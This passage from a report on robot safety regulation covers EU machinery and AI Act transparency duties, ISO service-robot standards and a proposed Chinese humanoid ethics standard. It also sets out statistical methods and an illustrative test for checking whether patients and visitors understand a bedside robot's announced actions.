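Whether a robot's AI counts as high-risk depends partly on what its maker says it is for. The amended definition covers components with a safety function, meaning that their intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure is dangerous. A recital excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience. A maker who presents the robot's announcements as protection may therefore face a stricter assessment than one who presents the same announcements as a convenience. The second maker avoids the stricter assessment only if a failed announcement would not endanger anyone.

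Some robots fall wholly or partly under other laws:

| Robot | Main product law | Duty to communicate planned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital delivery robot that goes on learning | Machinery | Applies, towards operators |
| Rehabilitation robot sold as a medical device | Medical devices | Applies only to risks that medical-device law does not cover |
| Toy robot | Toy safety | Applies only to risks that toy law does not cover |
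| Household robot vacuum | Electrical or radio equipment | Does not apply |
| Humanoid for household chores | Unclear | Depends on whether it is a "household appliance" |

The last row could matter most. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the laws on electrical or radio equipment, and the recitals mention washing machines with Wi-Fi. The maker of a home humanoid might argue that its robot is an appliance because it does household chores such as laundry. A regulator could answer that the robot, unlike a washing machine, can approach a toddler from behind while carrying a kettle. If the maker prevailed, the duty would not apply in homes, where people are least likely to have had any training.

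### ISO 13482 and ISO 25785-1

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary but gain legal weight when lawmakers or buyers refer to them. In the European Union, a machine that follows a harmonised standard (one the Union has officially referenced) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification.

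ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for service robots. Its published edition (ISO, 2014) already includes a clause on hazards that arise when people are not aware of a robot. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the revised edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft awaiting formal approval, a stage that began on 24 July 2025 according to ISO's records. By August, the testing company Intertek was already calling it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. This suggests that the industry expects publication in 2026, but does not prove that ISO has published the new edition. Makers who claim compliance should therefore name the edition they mean.

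The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 has clauses on mental stress (4.9.3), autonomous decisions and actions (4.12), awareness of robots by humans (4.13) and status indication (6.12.2). The clause on awareness has subclauses on safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification, so a maker who installs a lamp or buzzer also has to check the result. An annex links the draft to the Machinery Regulation's requirements. The final wording may differ.

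Understanding a robot's intent takes more than being aware of the robot. A clause on awareness fits the case of the woman in Macau well, because she did not know that a humanoid was standing behind her. It fits less well when a patient can see the arm clearly but does not know whether it is reaching for the cup or her glasses. The draft's annexes include sample test methods for boarding a lift and for braking distance, but none for whether people understand what the robot is about to do.

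The 2024 draft also excludes toys, medical devices and many cleaning robots. According to a footnote, makers should consider whether standard figures, such as those for how fast parts of the body move, suit the robot's actual users, especially elderly people and children. Anyone testing understanding should likewise consider whether the test suits those users.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover robots that need power to stay balanced, such as most humanoids. It is at a much earlier stage. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which the committee's experts review before a wider vote. Franklin said in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028.

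Even then it will not apply in a care home, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It refers makers of other robots to standards such as ISO 13482. A humanoid sold as a medical device to help patients walk would fall outside both standards. The transparency levels of IEEE 7001 could help fill that gap, but they are also voluntary.

### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

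Article 50 of the AI Act separately requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July.

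The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems covered. People must receive the information in a clear and accessible form, no later than their first interaction with the system. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, sets out four conditions: the product is an AI system, its maker intends it to interact with people, the communication is direct, and the other party is a natural person.

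Article 50 makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Most people can see that a metal arm is a machine, but a woman with dementia who talks to a furry companion robot may not realise that it is one. A maker that sells to care homes can hardly treat her as an unusual user. A notice given only at the first meeting would also do little for someone who forgets it before the next one.

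Article 50 may not cover some robots whose AI is high-risk. The July amendment lists the few articles of the AI Act that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 50 is not among them. If the software that talks is a separate system from the software that performs safety functions, the talking software should still fall under Article 50. If one learned controller does both, a literal reading of the amendment would exempt the robot that arguably most needs to disclose what it is. The examples in the guidance suggest that the Commission does not intend to exempt humanoids in general.

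Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text, which may include a robot's artificial voice. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks help detection software but don't inform a patient who is listening to the robot. Disclosing the use of AI also doesn't tell people what the robot is trying to achieve, or whether an employee in another city is steering it.

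China is considering broader rules. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans to consult the public on a proposed mandatory national ethics standard for humanoids. Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper that cites the news agency Xinhua, reports that the standard would require humanoids to make clear that they are robots whenever they are running. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact explicitly and in advance, and would be able to turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. Robots would not be allowed to encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them.

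The ministry was still asking for views on developing the proposed standard, so makers do not yet have a binding text or a start date. If it becomes mandatory, makers will have to comply with it, unlike ISO's voluntary standards. It could affect many robots, since China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

Continuous identification would suit people who forget, provided the robot does not repeat a sentence all day. A permanent visible sign would be enough for most people, with speech for those who cannot see it. Confirming contact beforehand comes closer to disclosing intent, because people cannot meaningfully agree to be touched without knowing what the robot is going to do. Agreeing to one wash should not count as agreeing to every wash that week, and someone has to decide for patients who cannot. The proposal covers only humanoids, although a robot arm on a wheeled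 base can wash a person just as intimately.

### What different measurements can prove

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes manufacturers responsible for assessing whether their machines conform to its requirements and for keeping technical documentation that authorities can request. Evidence that people understand a robot would belong in that documentation, and manufacturers can collect it in at least four ways.

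**Questionnaires** are the cheapest way to test understanding. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) developed the TOROS scale in English, German and Italian with 1,223 participants. Its 26 items are grouped under illegibility, explainability and predictability. After generating candidate items, they used an exploratory factor analysis to find which ones people tended to answer alike, then a confirmatory factor analysis to check whether the grouping held. The scale therefore measures something consistently across three languages, which most home-made questionnaires have not been shown to do.

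However, a patient can give a robot the highest rating on TOROS and still be wrong about where its arm is going. Because the ratings of the three qualities influence one another, a designer may not be able to tell from a low score what to repair. The scale's 26 items are also a lot for a tired patient. TOROS could usefully reveal that people feel uninformed by a robot whose behavior they predict correctly, but it cannot replace a test of prediction.

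**Prediction tasks** test this directly. Researchers stop the robot or a video partway and ask what it will do next. Some people will guess right, and a simple formula allows for this:

share correct = u + (1 − u)/k

Here u is the share of people who understand, and k is the number of possible answers. The formula assumes that everyone else guesses evenly among those answers. If 85% answer correctly when there are two possible answers, only 70% understood. With six possible answers, the same result means 82% did. The robot's actions also have to vary, or a person who always gives the same answer will appear to understand.

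Researchers should count dangerous errors separately, because someone who answers "I don't know" will probably wait, while someone who is sure that the blinking side is the free side will step into the robot's path. Another weakness of prediction tasks is that the question draws attention to the robot, whereas a visitor reading a message on her phone gets no such prompt.

**Time to a correct response**, compared with the time available, shows whether people understand the robot soon enough. Suppose nine people respond correctly in 1 second and a tenth takes 6 seconds. The average is 1.5 seconds, well below a 3-second deadline, but the robot would have hit the tenth person. The share of people who respond correctly before the deadline is therefore a better measure than the average, with people who never respond counted as failures. A fast response alone is weak evidence of understanding, since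 a person may jump aside because the robot frightened her.

**Near-miss counts** come from real use, so they include the distractions and odd situations that a laboratory leaves out. The Machinery Regulation already requires the Commission to consider accidents and serious "close calls" when it decides which kinds of machine need a stricter assessment. A maker has to define a near miss in advance, for example as any moment when the robot brakes hard within 30 cm of a person.

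Near misses are rare, so estimating their rate takes many encounters. If a robot passes people 300 times without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a hospital with 400 passes a day, a 1% rate would mean four near misses a day. A low count may also be due to a very cautious robot, or to staff who have learned to stay out of its corridor, rather than to people understanding what the robot intends to do.

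These measures can give different results. Goyal and colleagues found that distracted walkers moved more smoothly beside a legible robot but did not rate it better. A safety claim should rest more on what people did before the deadline than on what they said afterwards.

### An illustrative test for a bedside robot

The test below is an illustration. No law or standard prescribes it, and a maker would have to justify every number in it.

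The robot is a wheeled arm that brings drinks to patients. Its gripper crosses the patient's legs 5 seconds after its signal starts, and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop. A patient who wants to prevent the movement therefore has 4.5 seconds to respond.

*Participants.* The maker recruits five groups of 61 people who have never met the robot: older patients, people with little or no sight, people with little or no hearing, people with mild or moderate dementia, and visitors. Blind and deaf people need separate groups because a spoken sentence that works for blind people can fail for deaf people. Everyone receives only the introduction they would get on a real ward, so visitors receive none.

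The test gives participants a distracting task. Patients follow a radio programme or a captioned film and answer questions about it, while visitors write messages on their phones. Nobody tells either group when the robot will start.

In this test, each patient has agreed to a drink and knows how to stop the robot. She has two encounters with it, in random order. In one, the robot signals that it is bringing the cup, and in the other, that it is about to take her glasses away. She passes only if she lets it bring the cup and stops it before it takes her glasses, so a patient who always or never stops the robot fails. Visitors have to move a bag if it lies in the robot's path and leave it alone if it doesn't. After each encounter, a researcher asks what the robot was about to do, to find out why people failed.

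To protect participants, the cup has a lid and holds cold water, the gripper is soft, and the robot stops before it reaches anyone, whatever the participant does. A researcher holds a second stop button. For participants with dementia, a relative or carer also consents, and the researchers end the session at any sign of distress.

For comparison, other people from each group see the robot make the same movements with its signals switched off. If nearly as many of them pass the test, the signals add little, and the maker should not claim a safety benefit from them.

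*Pass mark.* In every group, no more than 2 of the 61 people may fail. If only 90% of similar people could respond correctly, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. Other targets need other numbers:

| Share of people who must respond correctly | Failures allowed | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 29 |
| 90% | 2 | 61 |
| 95% | 0 | 59 |
| 99% | 0 | 299 |

Each group has to pass separately. If four groups made no mistakes and only 40 of the 61 blind participants passed, the overall pass rate would be 93% even though a third of the blind participants misread the robot. The pass mark is also stricter than it looks, because a robot that 95% of people understand would pass in a single group only about 41% of the time. A maker therefore needs a robot that nearly everyone understands.

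With a 90% target, one person in ten may still misread the robot. That is tolerable only if a misreading leads to no more than a bump from a soft gripper. If it could lead to a scald, the maker should change the cup or the path instead of aiming for a higher percentage. People with advanced dementia could not take this test, so a pass would not show whether they understand the robot.

The maker has to check separately that the robot's signals are accurate. If 95% of its announcements match its movements and 95% of people understand them, people are correctly informed in only about 90% of encounters. Before recruiting participants, the maker could compare several hundred announcements with what the arm then did.

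A test result is valid only for the version of the robot that participants met. If an update changes how the arm moves or what the robot announces, the maker has to repeat the test encounters that the change affects. The Machinery Regulation requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from a machine's foreseeable evolution, so a single test before sale is not enough for a robot that keeps learning on the ward. Its maker could lock the signals and the movements near people, or repeat the test with new participants at regular intervals.
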